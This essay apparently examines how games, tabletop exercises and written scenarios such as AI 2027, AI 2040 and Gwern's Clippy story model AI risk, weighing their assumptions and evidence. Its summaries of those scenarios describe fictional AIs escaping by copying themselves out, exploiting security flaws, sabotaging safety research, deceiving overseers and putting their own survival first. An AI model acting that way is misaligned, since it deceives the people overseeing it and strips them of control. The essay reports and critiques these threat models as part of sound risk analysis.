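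But failing to prove that something is reliable is different from being unreliable. Banks can't prove that their record-keeping will never fail, so they keep copies and check them against each other. A singleton could do the same with its goals. The theorems don't even rule out all the proofs that the essay says are needed. Its example is two AI agents that can read each other's code and cooperate if each can prove that the other will. In 2014 Mihály Bárász, Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky and others showed that a simple program of this kind does cooperate with a copy of itself:

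1. Let C be the statement that both copies cooperate.
2. Each copy searches for a proof that the other will cooperate, and cooperates if it finds one. So if C has a proof, C is true.
3. The copies can prove step 2 from their own code.
4. Löb's theorem says that if a system can prove "if C has a proof, then C is true", it can prove C.
5. So the copies find a proof of C, and cooperate.

Here the theorem makes the cooperation possible, but the program is tiny, and the problem is artificial and much easier than keeping order across a galaxy.

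The stability a singleton needs also depends on how long it is supposed to last. For an even chance of surviving a thousand years, its risk of collapse can be as high as about 6.7% a century, since 0.933^10 is roughly one half. Over a million years, the same chance requires a risk of no more than about one in 14,000 a century. Factions, coups and changing values make a risk that low very hard to believe for any government people have known, but they do much less to rule out Caplan's thousand years.

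## Strategy games and role-play exercises

The designer of a strategy game chooses its rules, and these are assumptions about the world just as much as a novelist's plot is. The rules are easier to inspect than a plot, because players need to know what they may do and what counts as winning. A game can also surprise even its designer, because nobody decides the result in advance, whereas the visitor in Banks's novel *The Player of Games* beats the emperor because Banks chose that outcome.

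### A factory among the natives

*Factorio* is a computer game about automation in which the player crash-lands on a planet and has to build a rocket to get home. The player starts with hand tools and works up to mines, refineries and power stations that run themselves. Insect-like creatures live on the planet, and it is unclear how much they can feel. They attack the player's factory more as it pollutes more.

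In 2018 a blogger on LessWrong described trying not to harm the creatures in a strategy game. The blogger switched to solar power as fast as possible and looked for ore away from the nests. The only oil field in sight was in the middle of a colony, so the blogger spent a long time finding another. Then creatures near an iron mine began to attack regularly. Their camp was small and would have been easy to destroy, and the blogger could even imagine calling this merciful, since so many of them were dying in attacks on the base. The blogger left the camp alone, then got distracted and died in the game, but came away feeling an odd sympathy for the British Empire.

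The blogger used this experience, along with *Accelerando*, to answer people who find a slow takeoff reassuring. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. A well-meaning player who only wants to go home comes to see the natives as an obstacle.
2. The pressure comes from needing land and materials, and requires no ill will.
3. AI systems running a growing economy would need land and materials that humans occupy.
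4. So AI about as kind as a decent person could still push humans aside, perhaps decades after people had stopped worrying.

Step 1 is a report of what a real person felt, which a novel can't provide. But it comes from only one person, and a reader replied that they had aimed to destroy the nests as quickly as possible. Both players were also following rules that leave few alternatives. The player can't build the rocket without a large factory. The creatures can only put up with the factory or attack it, because they can't trade, sign a treaty or rent out an oil field.

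Players can change some of this with *Factorio*'s peaceful mode, in which the creatures attack only if the player attacks first. The player still has a reason to take the oil under the colony, but can no longer claim self-defence. No standard setting lets the creatures bargain. If they could sell drilling rights, a player in a hurry might often do better to buy them than to fight, and the game would then suggest that an AI economy would trade with people.

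Bargaining wouldn't necessarily save the natives, because real colonial powers bargained too. The United States signed hundreds of treaties with Native American nations and broke many of them. The argument can rest on this history instead of the game.

Neither of them helps much with another objection, which a reader raised in reply to the post. In a slow takeoff, small accidents would come first, and companies and governments would have strong reasons to fix the systems that caused them. Unlike the creatures in *Factorio*, who didn't build the player, people are building the AI systems and can change them along the way.

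### How Civilization makes research a race

In the *Civilization* series, each player leads a nation from the ancient world to the space age. One way to win the original game was to send a spaceship to Alpha Centauri, a nearby star. Usually only one nation wins, and the others lose however well they have done.

The games also have a technology tree, a chart of discoveries that each require a fixed amount of resources and certain earlier discoveries. A nation that meets these requirements always gets the discovery, and everyone knows from the start what the final discoveries are. Some discoveries speed up later research, so a nation that gets ahead tends to get further ahead. Real researchers don't know whether the next step is possible or what resources it will take, and their rivals often learn of a discovery within months.

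The rivalry is there partly to keep the game from being dull. *Civilization II*'s designer, Brian Reynolds, later planned a game about one group of people settling another planet. According to the game history *Alpha Centauri*, he decided that exploring and building weren't enough without competitors, so he split the settlers into seven feuding factions.

In 2018 the University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk released a modification of *Civilization V* about superintelligence. It replaces the spaceship with a series of AI technologies, as Quarter to Three's *This Civilization V mod is a product of the University of Cambridge* explains. Players build AI research labs and race to develop superintelligence. AI brings benefits along the way, and superintelligence gives its discoverer mastery of science. But if there has been too little safety research, a rogue superintelligence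 destroys humanity and the game ends immediately in defeat.

Gamepur's *Civilization V Receives 'Superintelligence' Technology Mod From University of Cambridge* lists "Orthogonality Thesis" among the technologies that players can research. Philosophers can dispute this thesis of Bostrom's about goals and intelligence, but in the game it is a discovery that a nation researches, like machine learning.

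The centre called the modification part outreach and part research, according to The Verge's *An institute studying ‘existential risk’ has made a Civilization mod*. It works well as outreach because players experience the choice between speed and safety themselves. As research, it can show only what follows from its rules, the most important of which is the rule for how players lose.

A small model with invented numbers shows why. Two equally matched players are close to superintelligence, and one of them is certain to rush. The other can rush too, or take care and come second. If both rush, there is a 40% chance that AI kills everyone. If only one does, the chance is 20%. Let winning be worth 1, extinction 0 and second place *v*. The undecided player can expect

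- 0.6 × (1 + *v*)/2 from rushing, and
- 0.8 × *v* from taking care.

In *Civilization*, the value of coming second, *v*, is 0, because a nation that comes second loses just as it would if all its people died. Rushing is then worth 0.3 and taking care is worth nothing. But if *v* is above 0.6, taking care is better. A government that expected the winner to share its medicines and cheap energy might put *v* at 0.9, while one that expected to be conquered might put it near 0. Whether countries would race therefore depends heavily on how bad they think it would be to come second. That is a question about international politics, but the game's victory rule fixes the answer in advance.

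### Intelligence Rising

Shahar Avin, who managed the *Civilization* project, also helped create *Intelligence Rising*, a role-play exercise for AI developers and policymakers. Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox had tried their method at more than 30 events with between 3 and 70 participants by the time they described it in *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (2019).

In the early version, players could choose their own roles and attempt anything they liked. A game lasted four to eight turns, each covering one or two years. Players negotiated and took public and secret actions. A facilitator then decided what worked, sometimes with the help of a random number generator, and told the players how the world had changed. In one game, three players played the presidents of the United States, China and the European Union. It ended in 2035 with unemployment at 17.1%, a mostly contented public and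 reports that someone had built human-level AI. Sources in the game were between 25% and 75% confident that the system was safe.

The unemployment figure is as precise as Stross's figures for computing power, and no better supported. Avin and colleagues recognise that outcomes in this version depended heavily on the facilitator's model of the world.

A later version has more rules and fewer roles, with eight players acting as the presidents and defence chiefs of the United States and China, and the chief executives and heads of AI research at Alphabet and Tencent. Each organisation has a limited supply of AI "talent", which it can spend on a technology tree or on products. Each unit of talent gives the player one die to roll for a project. A measure called "world chaos" tracks instability, including the side effects of AI.

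The rule for reading the dice determines how much a lead in talent helps. Suppose one team has four dice and its rival, with twice the talent, has eight, and compare two invented rules. If a project succeeds when at least one die shows a six, the teams' chances are 52% and 77%. If the dice must add up to at least 20, the chances are 5% and 96%. The team with less talent stays competitive only under the first rule. A game designer has to set the returns to research effort before play begins, whereas Eth and Davidson could only estimate them.

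In the small number of games they had played with the new rules, Avin and colleagues noticed that cooperation on safety seemed to help everyone and was often necessary for a good outcome. Cooperation was easier if it began early or if the players saw a common threat, such as a dangerous technology close to completion. Yet in almost every game, players kept putting as many resources as they could into more advanced AI, even when they didn't know what it would be good for and earlier advances had already caused trouble.

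The last pattern, players' constant pursuit of better AI, may reveal something about people, but the rules also encourage it. An organisation can spend its talent only on AI research or AI products, so a player who wants to hold back has to leave some of it idle. The designers made talent scarce partly to create "an adversarial tension" that would push players to be creative. They suspect that another pattern, in which players overwhelmed by their options choose research projects at random, is partly an artefact of the game. Letting players spend talent on something else they value could test whether the pursuit of better AI is an artefact too.

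In 2024 Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues drew on the experience of facilitators who had overseen 43 games in four years. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), they reported that AI companies usually ended up racing, with "firms emphasizing safety to governments but often deprioritizing it internally". Governments that thought they were falling behind sometimes used military force to stop the leader from deploying its AI.

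Axios lists these patterns under "What they found", in an article about seeing the future. The patterns do suggest things to look for. For example, anyone can compare what AI companies tell legislators about safety with the staff time and computing power they devote to it, and a gap would be evidence whether or not one had appeared in the game. A military strike is harder to check this way, and players can order one knowing that nobody will die.

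The facilitators were also awkward witnesses, because they had helped to produce the outcomes they later described. A facilitator who expects agreements to break down may rule, without meaning to cheat, that a spy succeeds or that an inspection misses a secret laboratory. After a few such rulings, players learn that agreements don't hold.

The games run by Avin and colleagues are also limited to a few years of very fast AI progress, partly because nobody can role-play the politics of 2100 and partly because fast progress makes the game more dramatic. They told players about this bias after each session. AI has advanced so quickly since 2019 that the assumption now looks much more reasonable, but the evidence for it comes from real AI systems. The games could not have provided that evidence because they all assumed fast progress from the start.

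### RAND's robot insurgency

RAND, a research organisation that advises the American government, designed an exercise around a single crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the scenario, in which participants play senior members of the US National Security Council who must advise the president. A session takes two hours and has two turns.

In the first turn, a cyberattack on driverless cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, the participants learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack for unknown reasons and are now spreading through the world's computer systems and taking over factories.

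RAND ran this scenario four times in 2025 with 50 participants in all. Seventeen were current or former government officials, seven of whom had been senior decision-makers. The other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere, 15 of them junior. One session had only current or former officials, while nine of the twelve people in another were junior analysts.

The main finding was that participants needed to know who had attacked, because they preferred incompatible responses to different attackers. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to deter further moves, for example around Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted China in an international coalition. If a rogue AI was responsible, they would need China's help immediately to lock down networks. They also looked for steps that would make sense in every case, such as isolating data centres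 that the attackers might have compromised.

The need to identify the attacker is partly built into the exercise. RAND withheld the attacker's identity in the first turn and made the uncertainty a discussion question, so it is unsurprising that participants wanted an answer. It is more informative that experienced people thought the responses would exclude one another. Other experts can check that judgement by asking whether the United States could reinforce Taiwan and share technical data with China in the same week.

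Participants also noticed gaps that don't depend on rogue AI. They doubted that the government could shut down selected robots and vehicles without shutting down everything, or had a plan for doing so. In one session, they pointed out that the AI would probably have compromised the telephone and computer networks they planned to use to coordinate the response. An engineer could investigate these claims about existing equipment and procedures without believing the scenario.

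They had less to offer against the AI itself. They wanted to know its motives, but the scenario gives it none, and it can't communicate. Their ideas for fighting it ranged from isolating an infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. In two sessions they discussed what the public should do but couldn't agree on whether to encourage people to destroy dangerous machines.

The exercise isn't evidence of how likely such an attack is, and Smith and colleagues don't claim that it is. They write that it is unclear how a loss of control might come about, and that they chose to "lean into" it because the harm could be so large. They set the attack in late 2025 or early 2026, and none happened in that period. RAND was planning for a crisis rather than forecasting its date, so the lack of an attack doesn't count against the exercise, and a real attack wouldn't have shown that the designers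 were good forecasters.

### The AI Futures Project's game

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, runs a role-play exercise about the months before and after AI overtakes people. Players take roles such as the US government, China, a leading AI company and the AI itself. Ω Labs' *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise*, an announcement for one session, says that a facilitator called "Reality" plays the rest of the world and rolls dice when an outcome is uncertain. Each turn lasts about 30 minutes and covers one to three months of game time. In earlier sessions, the story started in April 2027. In a session listed by a Montreal group under the same title, it starts in January 2028, when an AI can already work like a remote employee.

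In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Adler describes playing the AI in a simulation with about a dozen people. The AI's abilities grew at the pace forecast in *AI 2027*, whatever the players did to help it. Dice determined its values, which weren't evil but put its own survival ahead of doing right by humanity. The rules therefore set how fast AI would improve and chance decided whether it was misaligned, which are two of the most disputed questions in the field. The players decided a third, what people would do under those conditions.

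Adler admits that a human can't really play a superintelligence, because its plans would be better than any he could think of. This might make the game too easy for humanity, but the facilitator can compensate by deciding that the AI's mediocre plans work. A participant in another session concluded that an AI could take over early in the game by persuading the right people, but doubted that real AIs would be that persuasive. A player can announce that the AI has won over a general even though nobody at the table can come up with the words that would do it. *Universal Paperclips* also leaves out how its AI manages to take over.

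The AI Futures Project has varied the rules of its game, and one participant played two versions. Humanity won easily when an unusually worried and competent US government led an international agreement to pause AI, but the AIs won easily when China had the worried and competent government instead. The participant attributed the difference to the United States having far more computing power and more influence over other countries, which left China with little to offer in return for a pause.

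This is a good use of a game, because it suggests that it matters which country is worried and gives a reason that people can assess without playing. But each version was played only once. If humanity had an even chance of winning each, a win in the American version and a loss in the Chinese one would still happen a quarter of the time. Someone else involved thought China could have played more boldly, and the game began only about nine months before superintelligence, which gave China little time to try anything.

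Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues report that experience from more than a dozen such exercises, with hundreds of people, informed the forecast scenario in *AI 2027*. Running exercises is a sensible way to find moves that a few writers would miss. In Reichenbach's terms, the exercises belong to the context of discovery, so the writers still need other reasons to think that a move is likely.

Since its publication, *AI 2027* has supplied the starting point and pace for new games. If players in those games end up in a desperate race with China, that doesn't independently confirm the scenario, because they started in its world and had often read it as recommended preparation.

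### How to check a game

The best argument for taking these exercises seriously is that role-play has worked as a forecasting method elsewhere. Avin and colleagues cite research by Green, Graefe and Armstrong on how people forecast decisions in conflicts. Experts and novices both did very badly when they only imagined themselves in the other side's position. But when people took on the roles of the opposing parties and interacted, their decisions matched the real ones much more often.

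This makes a game like RAND's somewhat more credible, since the game concerns how officials would react to one another and to bad news. But the conflicts in that research were between people, and researchers knew how they had turned out. AI games add a machine whose behaviour nobody has observed and technologies that don't exist. Designers of a naval war game also have to make assumptions, but they can look up facts such as the range of a missile.

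Playing more games under the same rules reduces only the error due to chance. If a race had broken out in all 43 games of *Intelligence Rising*, and the games were independent, we could be 95% confident that the probability of a race was at least 93% per game, since 0.933^43 is about 5%. But that estimate would apply only to games with similar players and the same technology tree and dice. If the tree makes AI research look more predictable than it is, playing more games with it won't correct the error.

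Changing one rule at a time is a better test, as Hofstadter recommended for thought experiments. RAND plans to do some of this in future runs, and may let participants identify the attacker quickly or give them a country with better-protected infrastructure. If identifying the attacker makes little difference to what participants do next, the exercise's main finding will look much weaker. The organisers of *Intelligence Rising* could similarly give second place a real value, or let companies verify one another's safety work easily, and see whether the race continues.

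It also helps to run a game with different players, since officials outside Washington may not think first of Taiwan. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on sessions that used RAND's method with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. Changing the facilitator matters just as much in games where the facilitator decides which moves succeed. Two facilitators could rule separately on the same list of moves, and the organisers could publish how often the two disagreed.

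Designers could also test their rules against historical cases. From 1945 to 1949 the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, and it didn't use them to conquer the Soviet Union or to stop the Soviet nuclear programme by force. If a set of rules for technological rivalry nearly always led to war in that situation, its designers would need to explain the mismatch. One mismatch can't prove the rules wrong, because the real outcome may have been lucky, but several would begin to.

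These exercises take many sessions, and senior officials have little time. Language models could take their place in some sessions. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (2025), published in the CIA's journal, describes a platform on which language models play war games. A designer could run a game a thousand times, changing one rule at a time, to see which rules matter most. But the models learned how presidents and rogue AIs behave partly from novels and films, so the designer would still need human players to confirm the results.

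## AI 2027, AI 2040 and other scenarios written for the argument

The author of a written scenario decides everything that happens in it, whereas the players of a strategy game can take its story somewhere the designer didn't expect. Novelists also control what happens, but they usually put the story first. Gwern Branwen, the AI Futures Project, and Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares all invented worlds to show how an argument about AI might play out. The objection that a writer had no argument about the future in mind doesn't apply to them, but they still stipulated parts of their worlds.

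### A takeover with references

*It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World* (Gwern Branwen, 2022) depicts a fast takeoff using only effects already known from neural network research. An annotated version links the events to research papers.

A researcher at an invented company, MoogleBook, starts a routine experiment to satisfy a reviewer and goes out for the evening. The program, HQU, is learning a huge range of tasks and improving its own design. Overnight it works out that it is a program in training. It comes across a text about Clippy, an AI that turns on people to make paperclips, and begins to suspect that it is Clippy. It breaks into a badly written website, copies itself out, steals cryptocurrency, rents computers and finds a flaw in Linux that lets it into a billion devices. About a week later, its successor matches the best human brains at nearly everything.

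The references support many of the individual steps. Programmers do leave security holes, and neural networks do sometimes gain an ability suddenly. But the whole story depends on HQU's leap in ability on the first night. Branwen offers several possible causes, including a lucky line of code and a faulty processor, and admits that so small a model was unlikely to make the leap. Research papers can show that such accidents are possible without making this one likely.

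Some of the numbers are also less scientific than they look. In the story, the successor is a thousand times larger than the first Clippy and therefore "something like log(1000)", or seven times, smarter. Seven is roughly the natural logarithm of 1,000. The answer would be three in base ten and about ten in base two, and no measurement of intelligence supports choosing one base over another.

Branwen offers the story as an aid to imagination, and it works as one. A reader who thought a fast takeoff would need some unknown invention can examine the story as a possible counterexample.

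### What happens in *AI 2027*

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027* in April 2025 with the stated goal of "predictive accuracy". The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, is a former OpenAI researcher. In a 2021 scenario, he foresaw models that reason step by step and American restrictions on chip exports. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote *AI 2027* period by period until they reached an ending, then scrapped that draft and repeated the process. Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it more engaging.

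AI 2027 follows OpenBrain, an invented American company that is three to nine months ahead of its rivals. DeepCent, its main Chinese competitor, has far fewer chips. OpenBrain concentrates on AI that speeds up AI research, and the scenario expresses the speedup as a multiplier. At a multiplier of 1.5, OpenBrain makes as much progress on algorithms in a week as it would in a week and a half without AI assistance.

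Agent-1 reaches that level in early 2026. Agent-2 triples the pace in January 2027, and China steals the model a month later. From March, Agent-3 can do any coding the company's best engineer can, faster and more cheaply, and by June the multiplier is 10. Agent-4, which appears in September, is better at AI research than any human and raises the multiplier to about 50.

The agents also become less trustworthy. Agent-3 is honest only about things its trainers can check. Agent-4 wants to keep doing research and gaining influence, and it secretly plans to make its successor loyal to itself. The evidence against it is circumstantial. One sign is that it does better at some safety research when random noise disturbs its thinking, as if it had been working out how to sabotage the task. An employee leaks a memo about this, and in October, with DeepCent two months behind, a committee of officials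 and executives has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4.

In the first ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 builds Agent-5, which wins the government's trust by giving excellent advice. The American and Chinese AIs then design a successor that serves them both, and in 2030 it kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. In the second ending, OpenBrain slows down for a few months and switches to a safer kind of model. The new models turn out to be aligned, although the company had too little time to be sure. A small group of people may still end up with a great deal of power.

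### Forecasts and choices

Five supplements to *AI 2027* forecast computing power, timelines, takeoff, AI goals and security. In the interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (Filan, 2026), Lifland, a co-author of the scenario, explains that the story only partly follows these forecasts. The figures for computing power went into the story almost directly. The forecasts of timelines and takeoff came later, when moving the plot by a year would have taken a lot of rewriting, so they mainly explain the authors' reasoning.

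| Step in the story | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| Progress through 2026 | Trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores |
| Full automation of coding in March 2027 | METR's measurements, plus a judgement that the trend will speed up |
| Superintelligence in December 2027 | A model that relies heavily on the authors' estimates |
| China's theft of Agent-2 | The authors' choice, with a technical account of how it could happen |
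| What Agent-4 wants | The likeliest of several hypotheses, at perhaps 10% to 20% |
| The vote to continue | The authors' view that a race was more likely, with an invented count |
| Human extinction in 2030 | The authors' choice; Lifland thinks a misaligned AI would do this less than half the time |

The year in the title of AI 2027 was Kokotajlo's median forecast when the team started writing. By publication, his median was 2028, and Lifland's median for a superhuman coder was 2030. The team kept 2027 because all its members still considered it one of the most likely single years.

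The March 2027 date depends on how METR's trend continues. METR measures how long a coding task an AI can complete, counted in the time a skilled person would need. When *AI 2027* came out, the best models could do tasks of roughly 15 minutes with 80% reliability, and that length was doubling about every four months. In the story, AI must complete tasks that would take people years. A year of work is about 2,000 hours, or 8,000 times as long as 15 minutes, so reaching it takes 13 doublings.

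- If every doubling takes four months, 13 of them take 52 months and end in August 2029.
- If each doubling takes 15% less time than the one before, they take 4 × (1 − 0.85^13)/0.15, or about 23 months, and end in March 2027.

The 15% is only an illustration, but the date depends on some acceleration of this kind. Lifland argues that acceleration must come eventually, because AI will one day beat the best people at tasks of any length. The measure would then be infinite, and steady doubling never reaches infinity. This is a good reason to expect the curve to bend, but it doesn't show when. Lifland set the amount of bending largely by his sense of how much easier it is to get from 100-year tasks to 500-year tasks than from one-minute tasks to five-minute tasks, since an AI that can do a century of work has few new skills left to learn. He counts the difficulty of choosing the curve's shape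 among the method's biggest limitations.

For the takeoff, Kokotajlo and colleagues estimated how long people would need to get from each milestone to the next without AI, then adjusted for how much AI would speed up the work. A step that needs four years of human research takes about five months if AI makes research 10 times faster on average. They thought the changes they place in 2027 could plausibly happen five times faster or slower, taking anywhere from ten weeks to five years.

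Writing the most probable event at every point can also leave out events that are unlikely in any given month but likely to happen eventually. Lifland gives the example of something drastic that has a 3% chance of happening each month. An author who always picks the more likely outcome will never include it, yet the chance that it happens at least once in the 33 months from April 2025 to the end of 2027 is 1 − 0.97^33, or 63%. The authors tried to allow for this, but Lifland thinks they should probably have included more surprises.

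AI 2027 includes a second ending to show what success might look like, and partly so that readers wouldn't think the team was certain of disaster. The team had first tried to write a version in which humanity had enough time to solve alignment even if it was hard, but Lifland says they couldn't make the politics realistic. Vinge had similarly treated writers' inability to write a story as a sign of what was coming. The difficulty is slightly more informative here because Lifland can name the obstacle, which is that governments would have to agree to a long delay. But the same team published a story about such an agreement the following year, so writing one was evidently not the obstacle.

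### How the predictions have fared

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as in the scenario. They compared quantities such as benchmark scores, revenue and computing power with the scenario's figures. Averaging all the predictions gives 75%, but seven of the fifteen concern computing power, so they preferred to average by category. If progress continued at 65%, the rise from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff moves that period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

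Most of the qualitative predictions were on pace too, although some were easy. For example, the graders admit that AI companies already had written rules for their models' behaviour when the story came out. One prediction that missed was OpenBrain's lead of three to nine months, since the leading American companies were at most two months apart. This miss matters more than its size suggests because much of the drama in October 2027 depends on one company's committee making the world's most important decision. If two rivals are a few weeks behind, one company's vote to slow down has much less effect.

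*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), which the AI Futures Project published after July, raised the estimate to between 70% and 90%. Part of the change may come from the choice of predictions, since this review dropped several old ones from 2025. The reviewers found the section on early 2026, "Coding Automation", very accurate, but considered the mid-2026 section, "China Wakes Up", more of a miss. In that section, China merges its AI projects and concentrates chips at one giant site, and the reviewers saw no sign of this. The largest numerical error was an overestimate of how prominent AI would become in a survey of public opinion. According to a grader's comment at Second Thoughts, company revenue was higher than the story had predicted.

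The authors are grading their own work, but they publish the individual grades, so anyone can dispute one. A deeper problem is that measuring progress as a single pace assumes events are following the scenario's path. Progress could reach 65% of what the scenario predicted and still be blocked later.

The forecasts have moved in both directions. Kokotajlo's median for full automation of coding had moved to late 2029 by the end of 2025, and AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought it forward to mid-2028. The summer update made it slightly earlier again and introduced a method that relies less on METR's curve. The method starts from the multiplier by which AI already speeds up programmers and assumes that the gain, which is the multiplier minus one, doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo estimates that the multiplier is 2 today, that the gain doubles every five months,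 and that coding will be fully automated when the multiplier reaches 20. The gain therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and puts full automation in the spring of 2028.

The date depends heavily on the inputs. Kokotajlo regards 1.04 as roughly the lowest reasonable value for today's multiplier, and starting there moves the date to 2030. In an April 2026 survey, Anthropic's staff estimated their own multiplier at 4 on average. With that figure and a doubling time of 3.5 months, the date is spring 2027. Researchers can narrow this range by measuring how fast programmers work with and without AI, which doesn't require a story.

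### Does detail help or mislead?

The conjunction rule counts heavily against *AI 2027* as a prediction of exactly what will happen. In the interview, Lifland said Kokotajlo still gave about a 20% chance of human-level AI by the end of 2027. If the three probabilities are independent, multiplying that by 15% for Agent-4's particular goals and 50% for extinction if the AI is misaligned gives 1.5%. Including the theft, the leak and the vote would lower it further.

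The warning doesn't depend on that whole story, though. It requires only that AI automates AI research fairly soon, that it ends up with aims its developers didn't intend, and that people fail to stop it in time. If each of these has a 50% chance given the ones before, the chance of all three is 12.5%. If each has an 80% chance, it is 51%. A critic who wants to reject the warning has to argue about these three steps, not about how unlikely a 6–4 vote is.

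*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports the defence that detail makes critics say which steps they find implausible. Kokotajlo and colleagues add that concrete predictions let people find out years later who was right. Some of this has happened. Outside critics, including a blogger called titotal, found faults in the timelines model. The authors corrected it and moved their median back by a year and a half, and in December 2025 they replaced a graph they had drawn wrongly. Lifland accepts several of titotal's criticisms but thinks the critique was too dismissive of forecasting in general. He was also disappointed that few people wrote good alternative scenarios.

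Readers can only find errors in the order of the plot, however, and the most alarming events come last. One reader of the 2025 grades complained that predictions of benchmark scores get graded, while nobody can grade a claim about alignment until something goes badly wrong. That is mostly right, but the story contains one important earlier test. In the spring of 2027, OpenBrain's models stop reasoning in English and start using strings of numbers that people can't read. Kokotajlo and colleagues write that if AI still reasons mostly in honest English when it automates research, misalignment will be much easier to notice and the story will be "importantly different and more optimistic".

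Detail also makes a scenario more convincing, and grading cannot correct for that. Lifland says one reason for writing a scenario was that it "feels more pressing or real" than an abstract argument. The forecasters Tversky and Kahneman studied also found an event more believable when it came with a story, which made their estimates inconsistent.

### *AI 2027* as science fiction

In 2026 a blogger on LessWrong proposed reading *AI 2027* as very hard science fiction, the kind that takes one premise literally and works out what follows. The blogger thought that arguments about whether the forecast was plausible had drawn attention away from its plot devices. The race ending uses the old figure of the treacherous adviser, who makes the king rich before killing him. The slowdown ending depends on an aligned superintelligence, which the blogger compared to a genie in a bottle. In this reading,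 *AI 2027* assumes without argument that aligning a superintelligence is possible, because otherwise people would either build it and die or not build it, and there would be little story left to tell.

The familiar plot is not an objection by itself, since advisers have betrayed real kings. The point about alignment is more important, and it also applies to the race ending. Agent-4 has to make Agent-5 loyal to itself, and the American and Chinese AIs have to build a successor that keeps their bargain. These are alignment problems, and AI 2027 has the AIs solve them within weeks or months. If nobody can align a superintelligence, Agent-4 can't either. A cautious Agent-4 might then refuse to build a successor, like the machine in I. J. Good's story that was afraid of losing its job, and the intelligence explosion would stall. A reckless Agent-4 would build a successor and lose control of it,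 which wouldn't help humanity.

AI 2027 has a reason for treating the AIs differently from people. Agent-4 has 300,000 copies working at 60 times human speed, while OpenBrain's safety team has a few months. The AIs are therefore more likely to succeed, if the problem has a solution.

### *AI 2040*: a recommendation in story form

On 9 July 2026 the same group, the AI Futures Project, released *AI 2040: Plan A*, which it calls "a recommendation, not a prediction". In the story, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments delay it until 2040. Thomas Larsen, a co-author, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that development should take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

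Under the plan, the major powers agree to slow down and to verify that the others do too. Several companies in several countries keep building larger models at a controlled pace. The main mechanism, as *Total research transparency would be nice* explains, is that the parties let one another see all their AI research. A company then gains less from racing to a discovery, and outsiders can check whether its safety work is any good. In the mid-2030s the parties pause at AI that matches the best human experts. Around 2040 they hand control to AIs they are fairly sure have human interests at heart. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a mostly sympathetic review, notes that the authors seem careful not to call this last step wise.

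Published summaries give different odds for Plan A. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing an interview about the plan, report that the plan's authors give it or something like it a 5% to 20% chance. Timewell's *AI 2040 forecast explained* gives 3% to 15%, and 25% to 50% for Plan D, an all-out race and the most likely of the alternatives. On either account, the authors expect governments not to take their advice. Rodriguez and Cox add that Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe even under Plan A. Combined with their 5% to 20% range, that puts the chance that the world adopts the plan and avoids catastrophe at roughly 4% to 17%.

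Plan A also takes into account that the agreement might break down. One argument against Plan S, an indefinite halt, is that the halt would eventually collapse and the race would resume. Plan A therefore uses the delay to let safety research get ahead.

The most obvious objection to Plan A is that it assumes the political will it needs. *Introducing Plan A*, on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, acknowledges this, describing a scenario in which America "makes only good choices" while everyone else behaves naturally. One reader of the announcement thought that this hid two large assumptions. The first is that by 2028 American leaders have come to see AI as a race to superintelligence that they must settle with China, although most politicians treat AI and China as separate subjects. The second is that they leave the AI companies in private hands, although a frightened government might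 take them over.

Assuming political will is a smaller fault in a plan than in a forecast. A bridge design also assumes that somebody will pay for the bridge, but it can still be used to check whether the bridge would stand. Astral Codex Ten reports a similar defence from Kokotajlo, that the plan is meant as a minimum standard, so that when a politician proposes something else, voters can ask whether it leads to an outcome at least as good.

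A harder question is why the scenario makes hopeful assumptions about some things and not others. Another reader asked why governments that can agree on Plan A couldn't dismantle the supply chain for advanced chips instead, which would be easier to police than research. A member of the team conceded that such governments might well have the will to do this and that it was "plausibly as good or better", but worried that a secret project with 100,000 chips would gain more of an advantage if the rest of the world had stopped AI development than if it was continuing openly. The disagreement is therefore about secret projects and how long a halt would last. Readers can investigate both, but the story assumes the political will for Plan A and so leaves it out of the comparison.

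The architect's defence also has a limit, because governments often adopt half a plan, and half of Plan A could be worse than none of it. If countries published all their AI research but the limits on computing power fell through, everybody would have the best methods without having slowed down. One reader of the plan pointed out that countries couldn't take the methods back either. A story in which America makes only good choices won't show which parts of the plan are dangerous on their own. Another version could test this by having Congress pass the first half before the other party wins control.

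### Sable and the charge of unfalsifiable stories

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, use a story differently in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). The first part argues that training can't reliably give a superintelligence the aims its makers want. The middle part tells the story of Sable, an AI at a fictional company called Galvanic. Sable escapes, gathers money and human helpers over the internet, and eventually releases a disease that leaves people dependent on its help. The last part calls for an international halt.

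Yudkowsky and Soares tell the story of Sable in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* for readers who can't imagine how a program without a body could defeat humanity. One example is enough to answer those readers. The two writers don't present the plot as a forecast, and they say the outcome is easier to predict than the route, as in a chess game between a grandmaster and a club player. Their argument about training doesn't depend on the story.

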